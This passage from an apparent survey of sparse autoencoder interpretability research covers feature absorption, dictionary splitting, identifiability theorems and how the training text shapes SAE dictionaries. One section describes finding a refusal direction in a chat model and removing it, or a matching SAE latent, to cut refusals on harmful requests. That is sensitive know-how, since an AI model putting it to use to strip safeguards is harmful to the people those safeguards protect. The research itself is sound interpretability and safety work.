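Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. This meta-SAE takes each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary as input, in place of an activation, and reconstructs it from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones,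 operating systems and Californian cities.

A language model labelled the meta-latents. In a separate prompt for each of 1,000 latents, the model received the labels of the meta-latents that make up the latent and had to pick the latent's description from five options. It picked correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore approximately combinations of latents from a small one.

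This is good evidence against the view that a larger dictionary gets closer to atomic features. It is weaker evidence that the smaller dictionary contains the real units, because the meta-SAE, like the SAE it analyses, is trained to produce sparse descriptions. The direction for "blue square" is a sum of "blue" and "square" whether or not the network treats blue squares as a distinct kind. The meta-SAE also explains only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may include something specific to Einstein that is not in the list of parts.

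Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. When they used a single latent to predict a property of the text, the best dictionary size varied between sets of texts.

### "Starts with S", except "snake"

A larger dictionary can also damage a broad latent without removing it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a network uses the direction (1, 0) for words that start with S and (0, 1) for the word "snake". If we ignore everything else the network represents, its activation is (1, 0) on "sand" and (1, 1) on "snake". An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs both activations exactly.

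It can also do so with fewer active latents. Training can rotate the "snake" latent to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two directions, and change the detector of the "starts with S" latent so that it subtracts the second entry of the activation from the first. The "starts with S" latent then outputs 1 on "sand" and 0 on "snake", and the "snake" latent rebuilds the whole "snake" activation by itself.

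| Word and dictionary | "Starts with S" latent | "Snake" latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand", either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "snake", separate latents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "snake", after absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simplified SAE whose directions can vary in length, where the penalty on "snake" falls steadily from 2 to 1 as absorption increases. A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for something else, and they found the same pattern there. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature occurs only together with another. When they made four invented features occur independently, an SAE recovered all four.

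Their best-documented case in a language model is the word "short", where a latent for the word itself replaces the "starts with S" latent. They found it in a Gemma Scope SAE by prompting Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. A linear classifier trained on the activations could still detect that "short" starts with S. When the researchers deleted the "short" latent, the model's score for the right letter relative to other letters dropped sharply. Deleting the latent had little effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

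Gemma therefore represented "short" as a word starting with S, in roughly the same direction as other such words, and used this to answer. The exception for "short" was only in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from public collections, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They counted only clear cases, so the true rate is probably higher.

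By contrast, another Gemma dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and with a lower-case l. This split causes little trouble, because anyone who wants the broader category can combine the two. But someone who relies on a "starts with S" latent has no warning that anything is wrong, because its label still looks right.

### Why the best dictionary cannot contain a hierarchy

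Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives splitting and absorption from general conditions that every locally optimal dictionary must satisfy. A dictionary is locally optimal if no small change to it would lower the loss. Dorrell derives these conditions without assuming anything about how the network produced the activations.

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another for labradors, with an angle θ between their directions. The labrador latent's relative deviation is its value minus its average, divided by that average, so it equals −1 whenever the latent is at zero. −cos θ must lie within the range of this deviation on tokens where the dog latent is at zero. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is also at zero on those tokens, and the range is the single number −1. Cos θ must therefore be 1, which makes the two directions identical.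 At any other angle, some small change lowers the loss. A latent for Tuesdays doesn't force the directions to be identical, because it can take both low and high values when no dog is mentioned.

Training can make the dictionary stable in two ways. It can replace the "dog" latent with one for each breed, which is called splitting, or restrict it to breeds without their own latent, which is called absorption. Both remove the overlap between categories. A small dictionary doesn't capture the broad concept purely either. If "labrador" has no latent, the optimal direction for "dog" includes part of the labrador direction.

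Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. But when Dorrell ran the same SAE on computer code or French Wikipedia, some pairs violated the condition, and these tended to be hierarchical.

The theory also predicts that splitting has no natural end, because a spare latent can lower the penalty as "blue square" did. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every activation in the sample, except that activations on the same line from the offset b_dec share a latent and those close enough to b_dec need none. In the limit, the dictionary is therefore a list of the activations, and there is no reason to expect that list to contain the network's finest concepts.

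These results concern an ideal dictionary whose detectors can compute anything. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them could still be far from optimal.

### Features that form curves

Some multidimensional features seem to form curves. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle. An SAE can only approximate a circle with separate directions, and it can always use more of them.

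When latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, exactly rebuilding a point halfway between two neighbours gives a sparsity penalty of 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. The penalty never reaches 1, so another latent always helps a little, even though the circle has no natural divisions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the latents spread out along it, each covering its own arc. The gains became negligible after a few dozen latents, but on spheres with more dimensions SAEs could use at least 10,000.

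Latents that divide up a common feature are not available for rarer ones. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a surface that an SAE could keep dividing, and every other feature was either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

They do not claim that real SAEs behave like this, and their results give some reason for doubt. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped gaining after about two latents per dimension. A likely reason is that an SAE's detectors are too simple. If every point is at distance 1, a detector with a threshold of 0.9 picks out a narrow arc. But a point at distance 2 that lies 60 degrees away also passes, with a value of 1, while a point at distance 0.5 in the right direction reaches only 0.5. Dorrell's ideal dictionary does not have this restriction.

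Michaud and colleagues found few latents in Gemma Scope that were almost parallel to another latent, whereas heavy tiling should produce many. They examined these latents in one dictionary, and each one's nearest neighbour was never active. Tiling may therefore explain some splitting, but there is little evidence so far that it often does.

### How many latents should be active?

Researchers who compare dictionary sizes usually keep the average number of active latents per token, called L0, fairly constant. If they choose a bad value, it will distort the results at every size. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present in each activation. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still found many of them, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

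The mixing comes from correlations. If one feature usually accompanies another and the SAE has room for only one latent, a direction that includes some of both gives a better reconstruction on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had 4.88, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would reject the true features. Features that seldom occur together also mix, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

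One way to look for the right L0 in a language model is to measure how much the latents' directions overlap, since latents that mix features have more similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200, and single properties of the text were easiest to detect near that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching experiment had an L0 of at most 44, and the dictionary that missed "short" had an L0 of 59. Some of what researchers attribute to dictionary size may therefore come from too low an L0.

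Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single setting suits them all. Their advice also seems to conflict with the seed experiments, in which fewer latents recurred as k increased. Those experiments used other models, so the conflict may not be real, but a higher L0 won't necessarily make a dictionary both purer and more reproducible.

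### Forcing a dictionary to keep its general latents

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective to prevent absorption. Their Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, each including all the smaller ones. Training minimizes the sum of their reconstruction errors, so the first few hundred latents, for example, must reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the rest.

In the "snake" example, suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "snake" appears only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" latent is zero on "snake", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing of (1, 1), and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active at 1, the error is 1. Absorption now increases the smallest dictionary's error, which can outweigh the gain in sparsity.

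Bussmann and colleagues built activations from a tree of invented features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features into the specific ones. On Gemma 2 2B, their SAEs showed less absorption and fewer combinations of the "blue square" kind, but slightly worse reconstruction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) has the same goal but uses an SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses latents one after another to explain what the previous ones left over.

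Even with this remedy, the dictionary still depends on the investigator, who chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries or how to draw those sizes at random. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the same useful features are not guaranteed to reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

A Matryoshka dictionary is poor evidence that the network has a hierarchy, because its early latents have to be general whatever the network does. An ordinary dictionary is also poor evidence that the network lacks one, because the theory predicts splitting or absorption for any network that represents a broad category together with its members. Dorrell draws this conclusion about base64, and it seems right. In the case of "short", the network had the general feature, but the dictionary obscured it.

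The three base64 latents show that the network's activations differ between letters, digits and encoded ASCII, since otherwise no SAE could separate them. Testing whether the network also treats base64 as one category requires a different experiment. A researcher could train a classifier to recognise base64 using only letters, check whether it also works on digits, and then remove the direction the classifier uses to see whether the network's predictions get worse on both.

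## When could a dictionary method recover one true set of features?

A network might have a fixed set of features even if the dictionaries learned from it vary with the seed and the dictionary size. If the network's activations were sparse sums of a fixed list of directions, an SAE could still miss those directions because it had too few latents, a badly chosen penalty or too little training. Mathematicians studied this ideal case long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, and they have proved conditions under which a method could recover the directions.

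Suppose that every activation is a sum z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …, where the directions come from one true dictionary D* and at most m of the weights are nonzero. Someone who knows D* still has to find the weights, called the code z, for a given activation. SAE researchers have only the activations, so they have to find D* as well. Either problem is identifiable if the observations and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. Dictionaries that differ only in the order or scale of their directions count as the same answer.

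### When a known dictionary allows only one code

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them gives the zero vector without every weight being zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with at most m active directions. Suppose two such codes gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2m nonzero weights and would give the zero vector. Because any 2m or fewer directions are linearly independent, every weight in the difference must be zero, so the codes are the same. The theorem applies to dictionaries in any field. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* uses it in biology, in the equivalent form that any 2m directions must be linearly independent.

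The directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, because no two of them are linearly dependent but 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2 − d3 = 0. Codes with one active direction are unique, since 3 is greater than 2. The theorem does not cover codes with two active directions, since 3 is less than 4, and these are not unique. The activation (1, 1) equals both d1 + d2 and 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d3.

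Computing the spark of a large dictionary is not feasible, so researchers often use the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. Codes with m active directions are unique if (2m − 1)μ < 1. This is because if s directions are dependent, the other s − 1 must cancel the one with the largest weight. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (s − 1)μ must be at least 1. So if (2m − 1)μ < 1, no set of 2m or fewer directions can be dependent.

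In the example, μ is 0.8, the similarity of d2 and d3, so the condition holds for m = 1 and fails for m = 2. Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, (m − 1)μ < 1, which cannot guarantee uniqueness because it holds here for m = 2 even though (1, 1) has two codes.

The coherence condition is too strict to help with real SAEs. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites the Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, at least two must have a similarity of 0.035 or more, however they are arranged, so the condition can hold only up to m = 14. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs were this size but had 64 latents active at a time. Their codes could still be unique, because the spark can be as high as 769, but the coherence condition can't establish that they are.

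Trained dictionaries also overlap more than they have to. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and found the most overlap when they did not penalise it. A penalty reduced the overlap without lowering the model's score on mathematical problems. But they also fine-tuned the language model around each fixed dictionary, so this result doesn't show that the original model's features were nearly at right angles.

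Uniqueness is also of little practical use if two codes give almost the same activation, because a small reconstruction error could hide the difference. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring the squared length of every sparse sum to lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of its code, for some small δ. The difference d2 − d3 is (−0.6, 0.2), with squared length 0.4, while its code (1, −1) has squared length 2. The ratio is 0.2, so δ would have to be at least 0.8.

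### When the activations reveal the dictionary

Finding D* requires activations that combine its directions in enough different ways. Suppose m = 2 in a space with many dimensions. Activations for blue squares, with varying amounts of "blue" and "square", all lie in one plane. Activations for blue circles lie in another plane, and the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "blue". If blue things were always square, there would be only one plane, and other pairs of directions in it would describe the activations as well as "blue" and "square" do.

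Mathematicians had already shown that, if the codes are varied enough, D* is the only dictionary with its exact size and m. An investigator who knows neither number needs a stronger result, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They call the directions of D* atoms. Under their assumptions, no other dictionary of any size describes all the activations exactly with fewer than m active directions. A dictionary with fewer directions than D* would need at least 2m active directions for some activations.

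The theorem does not apply to the case of three colours and three shapes, where nine combined latents allowed a sparser code than six separate ones, because that case fails the richness condition. The condition requires every set of m atoms to occur together, including red with blue, and their strengths to vary so freely that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains the results. One direction covers every blue square if the proportions of "blue" and "square" are always the same, but no finite list of combinations covers them all if the proportions vary continuously. Whether "blue square" can replace its parts therefore depends on how their strengths vary, which is an empirical question about the network and the text.

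Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atom, and they never reconstruct activations exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle. If an SAE has the right m and comes close enough to the lowest possible error, it recovers the most common atoms even when its dictionary is smaller than D*. Their analogy is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and is tempted to coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are usually better.

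The guarantee covers an atom only if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. If the frequency of the r-th most common atom falls as 1/r², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary size. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees. A third theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a specific atom occurs only with a general one. A large enough dictionary then correctly shows when each atom is active, but may not recover its exact direction.

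Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, at the usual lenient threshold of 0.7.

They also found a general latent that split as the SAE grew, then returned in a larger SAE. In the smallest SAE for the Gemini model, the latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96 per cent of inputs with the prefix "ab". The figure was 24 per cent at 2,048 latents and 95 per cent at 131,072. The dip disappeared when they increased k, the number of latents allowed to be active on each input, in the smaller SAEs. This suggests that the latent had split because k was too small. Dorrell's ideal dictionaries would keep splitting, but they minimise a sparsity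 penalty, whereas these SAEs use a top-k rule.

This is the best evidence so far that larger dictionaries do not simply split features into ever smaller pieces. Grouping texts does not automatically produce this persistence, since the clusters from k-means, a standard clustering method, kept getting smaller as their number grew. The persistence is weaker evidence for atoms, because a common regularity in the texts could also produce a direction that every dictionary includes. The tests covered only the final vectors of embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as the natural next test.

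### From the best dictionary to a trained one

A theorem about the best dictionaries is of limited use if training does not find them. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that one training algorithm recovers every feature direction if the activations follow their model and certain other conditions hold. In their model, each activation is a sum of a few unknown directions with nonnegative weights. For example, a language model predicting the word "burglary" might combine directions for "muddy footprint" and "broken window". During training, the algorithm adjusts the offset in each latent's detector so that the latent is active sometimes but not too often. Chen and colleagues believe their result is the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm.

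The proof concerns activations sampled from the model. The paper also reports that, on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, an improved variant balanced reconstruction and sparsity better than existing methods and found more consistent features across runs. Recovery could not be measured there because the true directions are unknown.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) avoid this difficulty by defining identifiability without reference to D*. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited activations, would produce nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. Researchers can test this on any network. The authors acknowledge that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for recovering a true dictionary.

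It can be proved that two SAEs with low reconstruction error must nearly agree if two conditions hold. First, for any two activations, the directions active in either one must together be far from linearly dependent. Second, the latents must occur in varied enough combinations. One can also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. Two runs could therefore learn the same directions but identify different features in the same passage.

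Nelson and colleagues changed the top-k SAE in three steps. They let latents take negative values, added a penalty on nearly dependent directions, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. They tested on synthetic activations, built in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random directions, and on real activations from Pythia-160M. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions between runs and the overlap of active latents, which is the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

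| SAE | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic activations, the SAEs with the five-step encoder had a reconstruction error of only 0.001, so they had very probably found the directions used to build the activations. The earlier versions had failed partly because of their encoders. When the researchers kept the dictionaries from the second row but computed the codes with a classical algorithm, the overlap of active latents rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

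On Pythia, the same encoder gave the best reconstruction and the worst agreement. It also lowered agreement on DINOv2, a vision model. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to training, which may reach different solutions in different runs. Or Pythia's activations may not be sums of 40 directions from a list of 4,096. The reconstruction error was still 0.148, and when there is no exact answer, many approximations may be equally good. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that success on synthetic activations is a poor guide to what an SAE will do on a network.

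The two guarantees also depend on different assumptions about the sign of the weights. Chen and colleagues require nonnegative weights because the opposite of a feature's direction would often mean something unrelated. Allowing negative weights improved agreement on Pythia, but agreement does not show which assumption is true of the network.

### Recoverable in principle, missed in practice

Ordinary training can fail even when D* exists and the code is unique. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built activations in 64 dimensions from 256 random directions, with about eight or fewer active at a time. Random directions almost certainly have the highest possible spark, 65, so codes with up to 32 active directions are unique. More than 32 are hardly ever active at once.

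None of 200 SAEs with the ReLU design recovered the dictionary, which required matching every true direction with a similarity of at least 0.95. In the best of the ten settings, the SAEs matched 3.6 per cent of the directions on average. Doubling the training time at one setting made almost no difference. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with a more common optimisation method. None of these succeeded either, although a third of them could not have succeeded because they had only 128 latents.

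The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, because their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. On average at least 75 latents were active, more than the number of dimensions, and with that many latents an activation can have infinitely many exact codes. The uniqueness theorem compares only sparse codes, so it does not apply to these. The count of active latents includes some with extremely small values, but the SAEs' directions were wrong by a separate measure.

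Plascencia tested only the ReLU design and one set of random directions. The largest λ was 0.01, which is small for weights between 1 and 2, so the penalty may have been too weak to enforce sparsity, although similarity to the true directions had already fallen at that value. Other toy experiments have gone better. In one, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE recovered 50 features exactly at the right L0. Recovery doesn't always fail, then, but Plascencia's result shows that near-perfect reconstruction is no evidence of it.

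It also shows how far trained SAEs can be from the optimal ones that theorems describe. In some settings, certain directions occurred only together with a particular other direction. The optimal dictionary is known to merge two such features, yet no trained SAE merged any pair by Plascencia's criterion. Wang and colleagues prove that an ordered SAE with the lowest possible loss would recover D* exactly, given the spark condition, but the ordered SAEs they trained did not.

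### The geometry an encoder assumes

Even with a fixed dictionary, different encoding rules can give different codes. If the activation (1, 1) from the earlier example was built as d1 + d2, a sparsity penalty still favours 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d3 among the exact nonnegative codes, because its weights add up to 1.5 instead of 2.

The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* would pick d3 first, since d3 has the largest dot product with (1, 1), and give it a weight of 1.4. Subtracting 1.4·d3 leaves (0.16, −0.12). It would then pick d1 with a weight of 0.16, leaving an error of (0, −0.12). Neither rule recovers the equal amounts of "blue" and "square" that produced the activation.

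Each step of matching pursuit leaves a remainder at right angles to the direction just chosen. The method therefore suits hierarchies in which general concepts are at right angles to specific ones, while concepts on the same level may overlap. A standard SAE suits directions that are all nearly at right angles. On synthetic activations built from a tree of concepts, the matching-pursuit SAE preserved the relations within and between levels better than the other designs. Since the tree had the geometry that suits the encoder, this result shows that the encoder works as intended, but not that networks have such trees. *From Flat to Hierarchical* does cite separate evidence that language models place general and specific concepts roughly at right angles.

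*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that the design of any SAE's encoder limits the shape of the region of activation space in which a latent can be active. A latent can therefore single out a concept only if the activations for that concept fill a region of a suitable shape. A ReLU latent, for instance, is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a network represented temperature along one line, with "cold" at 0, "lukewarm" at 1 and "hot" at 2, no ReLU latent could be active for "lukewarm" alone, even if the network treated "lukewarm" as a distinct concept. Any latent that was active for "lukewarm" but not for "cold" would also be active for "hot".

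The number of features can also depend on whether a method treats concepts as directions or as points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a method that uses directions can describe the circle with a few directions that span its plane. A method that uses points can place landmarks around the circle, perhaps one for each day, and describe everything else as a weighted average of them. Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with atoms, because a small set of features whose strengths vary together can trace a curve, and they give dates and colour codes as examples. This defends their theory against the objection that curves refute it, but a method that uses points would describe the same curves.

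### What a theorem about D* cannot establish

All the recovery theorems about D* assume that it exists. They show that if the activations have this form and further conditions hold, a certain method will find the directions. Peng and colleagues say that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atoms exist, and that someone could treat its strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis. They have published computer-checked versions of their proofs, so the doubt is about the premises rather than the reasoning.

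Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, argue that researchers can rarely verify such premises, and that most guarantees fail when the premises are even slightly wrong. They conclude that, even without assuming that the observations are linear sums, one can still separate the hidden causes that two groups of observed variables share from those that affect only one group. This would help little if the observed variables were neurons and nearly every feature affected nearly every neuron, as superposition suggests, because almost no feature would affect only one group.

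Finding a sparse description that works does not show that D* exists. Any finite sample of activations has one, since a large enough dictionary can list the activations themselves. The claim that D* exists is substantial only if D* must also be reasonably small and have well-separated directions that combine freely. Even then, the richness condition in Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem is an idealisation. When m is 2 or more, no finite sample can satisfy it exactly, because finitely many activations always lie on finitely many lines.

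Researchers can still test what the hypothesis implies. If D* had, say, 50,000 directions, well-trained SAEs with the right m should reach almost zero reconstruction error at about that dictionary size. Leask and colleagues saw no such drop in SAEs with up to 98,304 latents trained on GPT-2 Small. Either D* has more directions than that, or their SAEs allowed too few active latents, or training missed the right directions, or GPT-2 Small has no such dictionary.

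## How much of a dictionary comes from the training text rather than the network?

Even a method that recovered every direction in the activations perfectly would pick up the influence of the text, because activations depend on the text as well as on the network. If two SAEs were trained on the same network, one using court judgments and the other children's stories, their dictionaries could differ without either being wrong. A more serious possibility is that a regularity in the text shapes the activations, and therefore the dictionary, even though the network doesn't use it.

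*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. In its simplest example, a network takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although every pair it receives lies on the same curve. Suppose y is always x² and the network only adds them. The activations that carry x and y lie on a parabola, and an SAE with enough latents could assign one to each stretch of it. Those latents would reflect a real pattern in the inputs, but the parabola plays no part in what the network computes, because it would add 2 and 7 the same way it adds 2 and 4.

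### Properties that always occur together

Suppose a network uses the direction (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for recipes, and the two always appear together in the training text. If both properties always have the same strength s, every activation has the form (s, s). An SAE can reconstruct these activations exactly with one latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) or with two latents in the network's own directions, so reconstruction error can't show which description matches the network. The sparsity penalty is 1.41s for the single latent and 2s for the pair, so it favours the single latent. More text of the same kind would only add points on the same line.

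The label is just as uncertain, because "French" and "recipes" predict the merged latent's activity equally well. A French news report would help. Its activation is (1, 0), which the merged latent can at best rebuild as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, while the separate latents rebuild it exactly. Researchers can run this test only for coincidences they have thought of, and a large collection of text contains many that nobody has noticed.

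### How much does a change of text change?

The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* used SAEs for GPT-2 Small to compare the effect of the training text with that of other settings. It counted a latent as matched if its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary was similar enough.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Training text | 6 to 29 per cent |
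| Number of active latents per token | 33 to 56 per cent |
| Architecture | 43 to 60 per cent |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | about 55 per cent |

Among SAEs trained on different text, overlap was lowest between TinyStories, which contains synthetic stories, and RedPajama, a broad collection of mostly web text. It was highest between RedPajama and the Pile, which is also broad, but even there it was only about half the overlap between seeds. The SAEs trained on different text also shared a seed, which should have made them easier to match. The post covers only one network and lets several latents share a partner, so its ranking of the settings is more informative than the exact percentages.

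In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid outside text by training SAEs on text that each network generated itself. They gave the network only the marker that begins a text and usually generated about 100 million tokens. On Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent of the latents recurred when the SAE was trained with another seed, compared with 13 to 22 per cent for three collections of instructions, a kind of text unfamiliar to that network. On Pythia 1.4B, two of the three collections did as well as the generated text. In each of five other networks, at least one of two collections of web text gave more recurring latents than the network's own text.

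Training an SAE on text the network wrote still has some merit. If that text always puts French and recipes together, the network must have learned to do so. However, the layer under study may represent the two separately, and the SAE would still merge them. Cho and colleagues call a latent "fake" if it is active on more than a tenth of randomly generated text. They found fewer fake latents in five of seven networks when they trained the SAE on the network's own text. This test is questionable, since a network might well have a genuine feature for gibberish.

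### Looking for refusal in web text and in chat

Researchers can find a direction for refusal without an SAE. They average a chat model's activations at the end of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. If they remove this direction from the activations, the model refuses far less often. A good dictionary for the model should presumably contain a direction close to this one, or a few latents that combine to form it.

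In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using text from the Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, for the other. They kept the other settings the same, and each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers then computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of requests and tried to rebuild it from each dictionary. One latent from the LMSYS dictionary rebuilt it at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile dictionary. The three most important latents in the LMSYS dictionary were active at the end of harmful or harmless requests, while one of the top three in the Pile dictionary was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

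The researchers then took the latent in each dictionary that was most similar to the refusal direction and removed that latent's direction from the model's activations on 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat latent reduced refusals more than removing the web latent did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

The training text mattered more than whether the model had been fine-tuned for chat. An SAE trained on chat text with activations from the base model, which had no such fine-tuning, rebuilt the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on web text with activations from the chat model. This also makes it less likely that the result was due to one random seed, although the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model. The chat dictionary did worse on web text, where it explained 74 per cent of the variance, compared with 81 per cent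 for the web dictionary. On chat text, it explained 81 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the web dictionary.

Later work suggests that better training text is only part of the remedy. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with tricks that did not appear in the training examples. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations was almost perfect. Classifiers that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 could, but they did clearly worse than the linear classifier on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half the gap, and training them on chat text from the start did about as well. More encouragingly, *Breaking the Block* reports up to three times as many high-quality interpretable features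 from a method that matches SAE training to the way chat models process conversations, though interpretability alone doesn't show that a feature belongs to the network.

### Is a missing direction a gap or an artifact?

Missing a feature doesn't make a dictionary's other latents artifacts, just as missing the stars in one part of the sky doesn't cast doubt on those an astronomer recorded in another. The refusal latent missing from the web dictionary is partly a case of this. Harmful requests are rare in web text, so a latent for them would seldom have reduced the SAE's loss. When the researchers used chat text instead, they found a latent close to a direction they had obtained by another method, so the web dictionary had missed something.

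The comparison with a telescope fails because a new training text can alter any latent, whereas turning a telescope does not alter the stars still in view. Any latent can change because a fixed number of them must together reconstruct all the activations. The web dictionary had a latent related to harm, but it was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and not specifically at the end of harmful requests. That latent responded to something real, but inferring from it that the network represents harm only as a topic would have been a mistake caused by the choice of training text.

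A gap in coverage is also a poor explanation for the half of the difference that remained in Smith and colleagues' experiment, since those SAEs' training data included chat text. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. If so, the linear classifier combines many concepts, and the dictionary is correct to have no single latent for harmful intent. Alternatively, Gemma may have the concept and the SAE may fail to learn it. Linear classifiers trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new tricks, so the SAE had lost some relevant information, but this could happen under either explanation.

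### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can estimate how much the text contributes by keeping the text and removing what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia networks of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k SAEs on five versions of the networks, which differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

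| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
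| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

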